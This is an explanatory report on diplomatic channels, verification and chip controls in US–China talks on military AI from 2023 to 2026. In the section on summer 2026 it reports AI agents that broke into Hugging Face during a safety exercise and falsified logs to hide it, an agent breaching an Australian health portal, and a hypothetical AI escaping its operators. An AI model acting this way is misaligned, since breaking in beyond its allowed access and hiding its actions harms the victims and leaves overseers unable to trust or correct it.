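# Leader-level and intermediary channels in AI talks between rival states

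## What these channels are and what a verification regime does

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed on a rule for artificial intelligence (AI) in war, under which no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the promise does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

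Neither country can see inside the other's command posts, so for now the promise depends on what the two presidents said to each other and on the deputies who speak for them. It is an open question whether such dealings can sustain an AI agreement when neither side can check the other's compliance. Most of the evidence comes from older bargains between rivals.

### Who talks, and what each kind of talk can do

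A leader-level channel consists of heads of state dealing directly with each other, by summit, letter or call, and the one deputy who speaks for each. It can commit a state because a president can order ministries and generals to keep a promise, while a diplomat can only send a recommendation home. But presidents have little time. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, and Trump's opening remarks alone touched on Iran, energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and American farm exports. The deputies therefore do most of the work of turning what the leaders agree into something officials can carry out. In 2026 they were Bessent, who leads for Washington on relations with China, and Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action,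 Bessent Says*, the two had met to create a dialogue in which each government can notify the other of AI threats.

The channel depends on the personal relationship between the two leaders, which is also its weakness. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but he had about two years left in office. A spoken understanding does not bind a successor. A formal treaty is more durable, but it needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate.

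A backchannel is a confidential line between governments that bypasses their ordinary diplomatic services. Either side can float an offer that it would never put on paper, and if the other refuses, both can act as though nobody had made it. From 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, used a backchannel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In 1971 the two broke a deadlock over missile limits while the official American delegation, unaware of their bargain, was negotiating the same subject. Secrecy also means that specialists who might catch a mistake never see the draft. Gerard Smith, who led the official delegation, complained afterwards that Kissinger had left the treatment of submarine-launched missiles unclear. The line between Bessent and He is not a backchannel in this sense, because both governments acknowledge it.

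Diplomats classify more ordinary talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts only, such as scholars or company researchers, and Track 1.5 talks bring both groups together unofficially. Expert talks can cover technical detail that a summit has no room for. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists subjects that Americans and Chinese could usefully discuss: how developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, how to notice that a system is behaving abnormally, how to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, and where the red lines for development might lie. Participants in expert talks cannot make promises on a government's behalf, but they can serve as intermediaries if the listener has some reason to believe them. An intermediary is a person, institution or third country that is not a party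 to an agreement and that carries messages or vouches for one side to the other.

Technical detail can also leak. Some safety methods make a system more useful as well as safer. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An expert who explains such a method to a rival may be improving the rival's cyber weapons. Participants may also reveal how advanced their own country's AI is, either deliberately, to win trust, or because it is hard to discuss research priorities without giving something away. A rival that learns of a weakness can target it. But governments sometimes choose to disclose their capabilities, and arms agreements seem easier to reach when they are willing to do so. Guest and Williams leave open whether disclosure speeds up a race to build more capable AI, because the formal models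 they compare give different results. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous; in a later one, it does so only where a small lead in performance greatly raises the odds of winning. They recommend choosing topics carefully, and their list suggests that there are still plenty to discuss.

An incident channel is an agreed line for warning the other government of a dangerous event, and a hotline is the best-known kind. Its advantage is speed, provided the two sides settle beforehand who answers and what sort of event justifies a call. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026, and Bessent described it in a speech of 10 November as a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a line works only if the other government is willing to answer. In February 2023,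 after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined.

### Misunderstanding and cheating

In the same speech, Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In a misunderstanding, both governments want to keep a promise, but they interpret it differently, or one misreads what the other has done. For example, if an AI system built in one country escaped its operators and broke into a power company's network in the other, the second country's government might mistake the accident for an attack. A prompt, believable call could stop it from retaliating.

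Wording causes similar trouble. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' published summaries of the meeting and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. The November promise is even looser. Bessent referred in one sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are not the same. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems. Officials could probably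 settle much of this by talking, if their superiors wanted it settled. Their superiors may not, because a vague promise lets each leader claim at home what suits him. Liu calls the May wording a "mutually useful ambiguity".

Cheating is a different problem, because a government may understand exactly what it agreed to and still gain by secretly breaking its word. For military AI, that gain is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. Speed appeals to other militaries too, because a force that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that does not.

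A simple calculation shows why talk can clear up misunderstanding but may fail to prevent cheating. Suppose a government scores 3 if both sides keep a promise, 2 if it alone breaks the promise, 1 if both break it, and 0 if it alone keeps it. It does best when both sides keep the promise, so its only doubt is whether the other side will. If the other side keeps its word with probability *p*, keeping the promise is worth 3*p* on average, and breaking it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reassurance can be enough in such a game because it raises *p*.

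If being the only one to break the promise instead brings 4, the value of breaking it becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is larger than 3*p* for any *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if a summit left each president certain of the other's good faith, the gain from cheating would still be 1. Real governments meet again and care about their reputations, which changes these payoffs, but talk alone cannot change them. A government seldom knows which of the two games its rival is playing.

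### What a verification regime adds

A verification regime is a set of agreed rules and tools, such as inspections, data exchange and sensors, that each party uses to check that the other keeps its promise. It lowers the expected reward for cheating. If a cheat has a chance *d* of being discovered early enough for the other side to drop its own restraint, the expected score for cheating on a faithful partner falls from 4 to 4 − 3*d*. Once *d* is above one third, cheating scores less than keeping the promise, so inspectors could miss more than half of all breaches and still deter cheating.

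The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows how a verification regime works. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with each one's location and unique identifier, and it sent notices of changes between lists. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists. At a missile base they picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end to show the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. A country hiding extra warheads risked being caught if the inspectors picked a missile that carried them. The regime still depended on both countries' consent. Inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic and did not resume, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February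 2026.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help or permission. They go on working after a treaty collapses, but they can detect only what shows from outside. A satellite can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose, so New START also provided for inspections. The treaty protected satellite monitoring too, by forbidding each party to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them. Neither tool is well suited to verifying the promise of November 2026. A satellite cannot show whether a person or a program decided to fire, and an inspector would need access to command software that no military is likely to show a rival.

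When inspection isn't possible, governments can still give evidence of good faith. A costly signal is a step that a state would lose too much by taking if it planned to cheat, so taking it is evidence of good intent. Warmth at a summit is mostly not a costly signal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* recounts that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport, but a leader who meant to break a promise about military AI could have done so just as easily. Reciprocal unilateral measures are matching steps that each side announces on its own, without a treaty. Governments can take these quickly and reverse them just as quickly. Reciprocal support for reforms means that each government backs changes that the other's leader seeks, at home or in international bodies, or makes them easier to carry out. This gives each leader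 a stake in the other's success, which cheating would put at risk.

### Why chip controls enter every conversation

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a US government licence before selling China the most advanced processors used to train and run AI models. These controls affect every US–China meeting on AI because Washington is asking Beijing to cooperate on the technology's dangers while trying to keep China behind in developing it.

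The rules date from October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. They targeted technology that could serve China's military modernisation, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could get around the rules by renting time on those chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this arrangement. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department issued a rule against it. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)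 gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China may buy under licence.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. According to Mint, Bessent's own department, the Treasury, directed the rule and wrote it with the National Security Council. Bessent therefore asks He Lifeng for cooperation on AI risk while helping to decide how much computing power Chinese companies may rent. He sees no contradiction, and told CNBC that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His answer also suggests that Washington is not relying much on the promise. A Chinese official could fairly wonder whether talk of shared danger is partly a way to slow China down, and chip controls strengthen that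 suspicion.

### Seven dealings between rivals

Seven cases bear on whether an agreement can last in such conditions. Each involved rivals, relied heavily on a leader or go-between, and began with weak or no verification. Three concern AI and are unfinished: the talks under Joe Biden and Xi in 2023 and 2024, those under Trump and Xi since 2025, and the work of scholars, executives and third countries as go-betweens. The other four have known outcomes: the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi against commercial cyber theft; the private messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev leading up to the 1963 test ban; Ronald Reagan's dealings with Mikhail Gorbachev while Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union; and, treated as one case, two arms commitments made without inspections, the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991.

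All four of the older cases produced some kind of commitment, and private approaches between rivals that failed to produce one left less of a record. This group of cases will therefore tend to make such channels look more effective than they are. It is better suited to showing how a promise held or failed once leaders had made it than to estimating how often leaders manage to make one.

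## Biden and Xi, 2023–2024: the first government talks on AI

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. In response, Beijing held large military drills around the island and suspended several sets of talks with Washington, including military, law enforcement and climate talks, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk. President Joe Biden had no power to stop the trip, though his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had spoken to Pelosi about it beforehand. Sullivan later said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that the visit did Taiwan far more harm than good. Any understanding between presidents carries the risk that one side will break off contact over something the other president does not control.

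Biden and Xi tried to repair the damage when they met in Bali that November, and agreed that senior aides should open a "strategic channel". During the balloon incident three months later, Beijing declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for crises. Kimmel thinks a hotline for AI accidents could also go unanswered, since a serious accident would probably be as politically charged as the balloon.

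### The road to Woodside

Sevastopulo (2024), in *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China*, describes what happened next, based on interviews with officials on both sides. In May 2023 Sullivan flew to Vienna to meet Wang Yi, who had become China's top foreign policy official in January and would soon be foreign minister as well. They talked in a hotel for more than eight hours over two days. Only four officials from each side came to dinner, so that the two men could put aside their talking points. The two men had kept their preparations secret, but on 11 May an American official briefed reporters on the talks, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023).

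Sullivan and Wang did not persuade each other of much. Wang used the meetings to insist that Taiwan was a red line, reject the American description of the relationship as a competition, and object to export controls. Sullivan told Sevastopulo that he had never expected to change Chinese policy. But each man gained a better idea of what the other's government would do and why. Temperament helped. Chinese officials said they preferred dealing with Sullivan, although they considered him tough, and the Americans preferred Wang to his predecessor, Yang Jiechi, whose first meeting with Biden's team had turned into a public row.

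In Malta that September, Sullivan and Wang worked out what Biden and Xi could announce at a summit. They discussed a possible trade in which Washington would lift sanctions on a Chinese government forensic institute and Beijing would crack down on exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. They also talked about reopening the military channels that Beijing had shut and starting a dialogue on AI.

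Biden and Xi met for four hours in November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. They affirmed that their governments should bring experts together to address the risks of advanced AI systems, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Unofficial talks between experts had helped prepare for this, and a participant said AI would probably not have reached the leaders' agenda without them, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Unlike the fentanyl item, the AI item did not require either side to give anything up, and Washington had tightened its chip controls only a month earlier.

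### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting took six months to arrange. Xi and Wang had seemed serious at Woodside about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in April 2024 to go ahead with formal talks, and the delegations met on 14 May.

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the US delegation. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese readout, translated by the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, also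 lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces.

The two sides had announced different purposes. American officials said they wanted to discuss risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and sought no particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also stressed that US policies were not open to negotiation, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Beijing's agenda covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room to discuss chip controls, which Washington had just said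 it would not negotiate.

In its readout, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing called them "in-depth, professional and constructive" and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. It also said that it had stated its position on American "restrictions and repression", in the wording of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Each government left the other's complaint out of its summary. Both endorsed further contact in general terms, but neither announced a date.

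*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* gives a harsher account, based on four people who were in the room. They said that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, whatever they had told reporters, and that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and so was well placed to know, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He overstates the contrast, because the Chinese delegation included officials from several technical agencies. He also favours much tighter chip controls, and a story of Chinese bad faith supports that case.

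Ryan Hass, who helped run Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He instead blames poor preparation, which let each side arrive with its own idea of the agenda. Before Woodside, Sullivan and Wang had spent months settling what the leaders would announce, but nobody seems to have done the same for Geneva.

If Hass is right, diplomats could save such talks by agreeing on an agenda first. If McGuire is right, better preparation would not have changed Beijing's aim of using the dialogue to gain access to American technology. The published agendas fit both accounts, since they show a failure to prepare and also that Beijing wanted to raise the subject Washington most wanted to avoid.

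When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, he and Wang agreed to arrange a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", Xinhua (2024) reported. It did not take place before Biden left office. The likeliest reasons are the dispute over the agenda and the American election, which was ten weeks after Sullivan's visit. Washington still refused to bargain over chips, so Beijing had little reason to hurry, and it could not count on the next president to continue the talks. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in May that Donald Trump might suspend them if he won.

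### The Lima sentence

Eleven days after Trump won the election, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese text, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, is the same except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The two governments' accounts rarely match this closely. Because these do, neither government can later claim to have agreed to something else.

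According to the next sentence of the American readout, the two leaders also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's English text does not include this statement.

Sullivan had wanted the nuclear commitment since at least June 2023, five months before Woodside. In a speech that month, reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he proposed a global accord to stop AI programs from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it began well before Geneva. He attributes the delay to Chinese officials' distrust of American proposals for reducing risk and to Russia's opposition to similar language in international bodies, which meant that Beijing would be breaking with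 Moscow by agreeing. China therefore had to make a small diplomatic sacrifice to agree, though it gave up nothing militarily.

Kimmel adds that in 2024 the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which a leader orders or withholds a nuclear strike. He does not say that its members drafted the Lima wording, and neither government mentioned the group in its readout. But the group and the Lima wording covered the same subject, which was far narrower than that of the Geneva talks.

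Beijing's position shifted during that year. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a statement from an international meeting in Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

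The sentence is vague. It does not mention artificial intelligence, and only its place in a paragraph about AI makes the connection. The leaders affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to act. They did not define "human control" or say where "the decision" begins. Both governments could therefore claim that a human had decided even if an AI system had read the radar, concluded that an attack was under way, chosen the targets and left a president a few minutes to approve.

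They agreed on no means of checking either, and Sullivan notes that algorithms are much harder to verify than warheads.

This may not matter much for the core of the promise. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and a leader would seem to gain little by giving up the power to order or forbid a nuclear war. Under the payoffs set out earlier, the core promise is closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to cheat is stronger in warning and planning, where AI could save minutes, and the Lima wording does not clearly cover either.

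### Presidents and deputies

Biden and Xi gave the talks their authority. At Bali they gave their aides a mandate to talk, at Woodside they told their governments to discuss AI, and in Lima they personally endorsed a sentence that would have carried less weight coming from Yang or Center. Kimmel, who has worked under such instructions, says that signals from leaders give officials "top-cover for practical engagement". Chinese officials presumably need a good deal of this cover to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans, because their system is so centralised.

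Biden and Xi had also known each other for more than ten years. Sullivan, a loyal aide to Biden, said that the two men put their notes aside towards the end of their Lima meeting and reflected on this, and that they had "always been straight with one another". In the Chinese readout of the same meeting, Xi warned that the United States would undermine trust between the two countries if it kept saying one thing and doing another.

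The Sullivan–Wang channel made the mandate workable. The balloon incident derailed the Bali understanding after only three months, and by the officials' own accounts, the talks in Vienna got the relationship moving again. In Malta, Sullivan and Wang put an AI dialogue on the list of items for Woodside, and they kept it there in 2024. When Sullivan met Xi in Beijing that August, the two discussed carrying out the Woodside commitments, including those on AI safety, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan has not said how much of the Lima wording he and Wang negotiated in person.

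The deputies agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but it never happened. They also could not bargain over chip controls, because Biden had no intention of relaxing them. In Lima, Xi dismissed the American policy of "small yard, high fence", which means strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Sullivan told reporters that neither Xi's objection nor Biden's answer was surprising.

According to both governments' readouts, the United States and China had each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. This is a modest case of reciprocal support for reforms, since each helped the other shape an international body's position. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the co-sponsorship is weak evidence of what either government would do if it required a real sacrifice.

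### Whether the talks achieved anything

Former US officials are among the sceptics about official AI talks with China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, considers their scepticism appropriate. Almost nobody disputes it in the case of Geneva. Even Sullivan concedes that the meeting had no significant results, though he says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The main disagreement is over the importance of the Lima sentence. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the overall outcome modest and ranks the sentence as the most significant advance. Sullivan goes further, arguing that it showed the two countries can manage a shared danger while competing hard.

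McGuire calls the sentence sensible and important, but not a template for harder agreements. He argues that nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He wrote this before Trump and Xi reached their looser understanding on military operations in November 2026, which appears to go further. That understanding would weaken his argument only if both armed forces actually slow down to follow it, and nobody outside them can tell whether they do.

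A small survey by Kimmel gives Sullivan's side some support. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive discussion, and one was nuclear risk. The sample is small and drawn from one man's contacts, and the officials may have been swayed because nuclear risk was the one subject on which Washington and Beijing had already agreed. Their view still carries some weight because they have watched many such talks fail.

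The evidence best supports the limited claim that the two governments agreed on identical wording about an act neither was planning, and learned how long even that could take to negotiate. The talks did not show that either country would accept a limit on something it wanted to do with AI.

### What outlasted Biden

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether President-elect Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. Biden also had not carried messages between Xi and Trump.

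Both governments had published the sentence, and American specialists writing in 2026 still treat it as something the two countries agreed. The Sullivan–Wang channel, however, ended when Sullivan left office in January 2025, although Wang stayed in his post. Kimmel's 2026 proposals include "renewing" discussions on nuclear risk, which suggests that the working group had lapsed too. The Geneva dialogue had no successor until May 2026, two years after the first meeting, when Trump and Xi announced that their governments would talk about AI again.

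The gap also shows the deputies' role under Biden, when Sullivan and Wang worked out in advance much of what the leaders would say to each other. CSIS's *Don't Blink* explains that in early 2025 Trump wanted to deal with Xi in person, but Xi would not risk an unscripted meeting. Tariffs then worsened relations in April, and for weeks neither government would be the first to propose even lower-level trade talks.

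## Trump and Xi, 2025–2026: personal summits and a channel for AI incidents

The officials who now handle AI between Washington and Beijing got to know each other in tariff talks. Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva in May 2025, a month after the tariff war broke out, to negotiate lower duties, and later met in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. In Kuala Lumpur they worked out a truce, which Trump and Xi confirmed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. For a year, Beijing would suspend new export limits on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington would suspend a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce did not address the dangers of AI, but by the time the presidents took up that subject in 2026, their two deputies had been bargaining with each other for a year.

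Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. The announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

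### Why each government wanted to talk

In May Bessent gave a narrow reason for the talks, saying he wanted to keep powerful AI models from "non-state actors", meaning criminals, terrorists and anyone else outside government. That spring the American company Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A gang with such a model could attempt computer break-ins that had previously required the resources of an intelligence service. This was an easy first subject because both governments could fear it without accusing each other.

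On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also cited the Mythos model in an essay warning that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological or financial emergencies. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, worried that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and she asked for a way to communicate about incidents. Neither spoke for the government, but according to aisafetychina, such views help shape the debate inside China.

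Beijing also had a trade reason to want an AI dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets Xi's conduct in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would help if it made Washington more reluctant to upset the relationship.

Some Chinese commentators thought Washington's motives were just as self-interested. In July Asia Times reported their view that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. McGuire, the former Biden official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In either case, a government that still expects to win the race has little wish to limit AI.

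Two accidents followed that summer. In July nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In both cases the developer's own agents were responsible, not a thief or terrorist who had got hold of a model, and the Australian breach reached another country's government.

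The presidents had decided to talk two months before these incidents, but the incidents may explain why the American agenda changed. In May Bessent had spoken of keeping models away from outsiders; by September he was proposing that the two governments warn each other when something went wrong. Xiao and other Chinese scholars had suggested this before any of the break-ins, so the idea was not purely a response to them.

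### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. On Sunday, 20 September, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the Chinese side presented the AI discussion as part of its consultations on economic and trade issues.

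Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before meeting him, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. At the White House, however, Xi spoke of a responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the visit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had said in May that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

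They agreed on the channel anyway, five days after Bessent announced the proposal. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Beijing's list the next day as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same AI passage, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

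| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement in the list |

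An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Under either wording, the exchange should have been over by the end of November. Both governments called it the "next" exchange, which suggests they count the New York talks as the first. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while VOA described a round of talks around or during the Asia-Pacific summit there.

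By 4 December 2026, no report had appeared that the exchange took place. If the presidents' busy hour together in Shenzhen counted as the exchange, the specialists still have to meet. Otherwise, the two governments either missed the first date they had set or met without announcing it.

### Trump's word for AI

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. After his talks with Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name "super intelligence", and the White House listed the new term among the points the two leaders had agreed on. Beijing's list used "AI" throughout. An unnamed foreign ministry spokesperson politely declined to adopt the new term, saying that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

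Although the name itself matters little, anyone can check whether Beijing uses it, whereas outsiders cannot check compliance with the year's other understandings on AI. If Xi promised to use the name, his government broke that promise within a day. More probably, he said something polite and the White House reported it as an agreement.

In May the White House had similarly announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* pointed out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. In September Beijing did publish a softer statement, saying that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Beijing's silence about an American claim therefore does not prove the claim false. Xi may have agreed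 but preferred not to publish it, or his officials may not have found acceptable words yet.

The incident channel is on much firmer ground, because both governments described it in writing and in nearly identical terms.

### What an alert would involve

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

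The specialists VOA interviewed would set different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Had the July agents broken into a Chinese platform, Washington would have had to call Beijing under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold produces many calls, each of which reveals something to a rival about what American or Chinese systems can do, but with a high threshold the call may come only after people have been hurt, when the pressure to retaliate is strongest.

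Governments also have to know that an incident has happened. Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Even a company that wants to report may be slow to realise that it should. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing could have spent those four days looking for the culprit without help from Washington, which would not have known either.

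Neither text names the people who would send and receive alerts. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury does not supervise AI laboratories. Triolo would give the job to dedicated technical staff in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says warnings should go quickly to the leaders if an incident involves the systems that control nuclear weapons. These arrangements have to exist before a crisis, though even a working line may go unanswered, as one did during the balloon affair.

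The texts also do not specify whether a government that sends an alert must shut the system down or hand over its logs. Nor do they specify whether the government that receives it must hold off retaliating while its engineers examine the evidence, or whether it may publish the warning. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that sends an alert admits that one of its companies has lost control of a system. If it expects its rival to exploit the weakness or use it as a pretext for new restrictions, it will be tempted to wait and see whether anyone notices.

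Deliberate attacks using AI, which Sisson distinguishes from accidents during AI research, pose a worse problem. A government could carry out an attack and report it as an accident, and the victim could not tell the difference from the alert alone. The channel can therefore help an honest government explain itself if the other government is already inclined to believe it. The victim would still have to rely on its own investigators to catch a government that lies.

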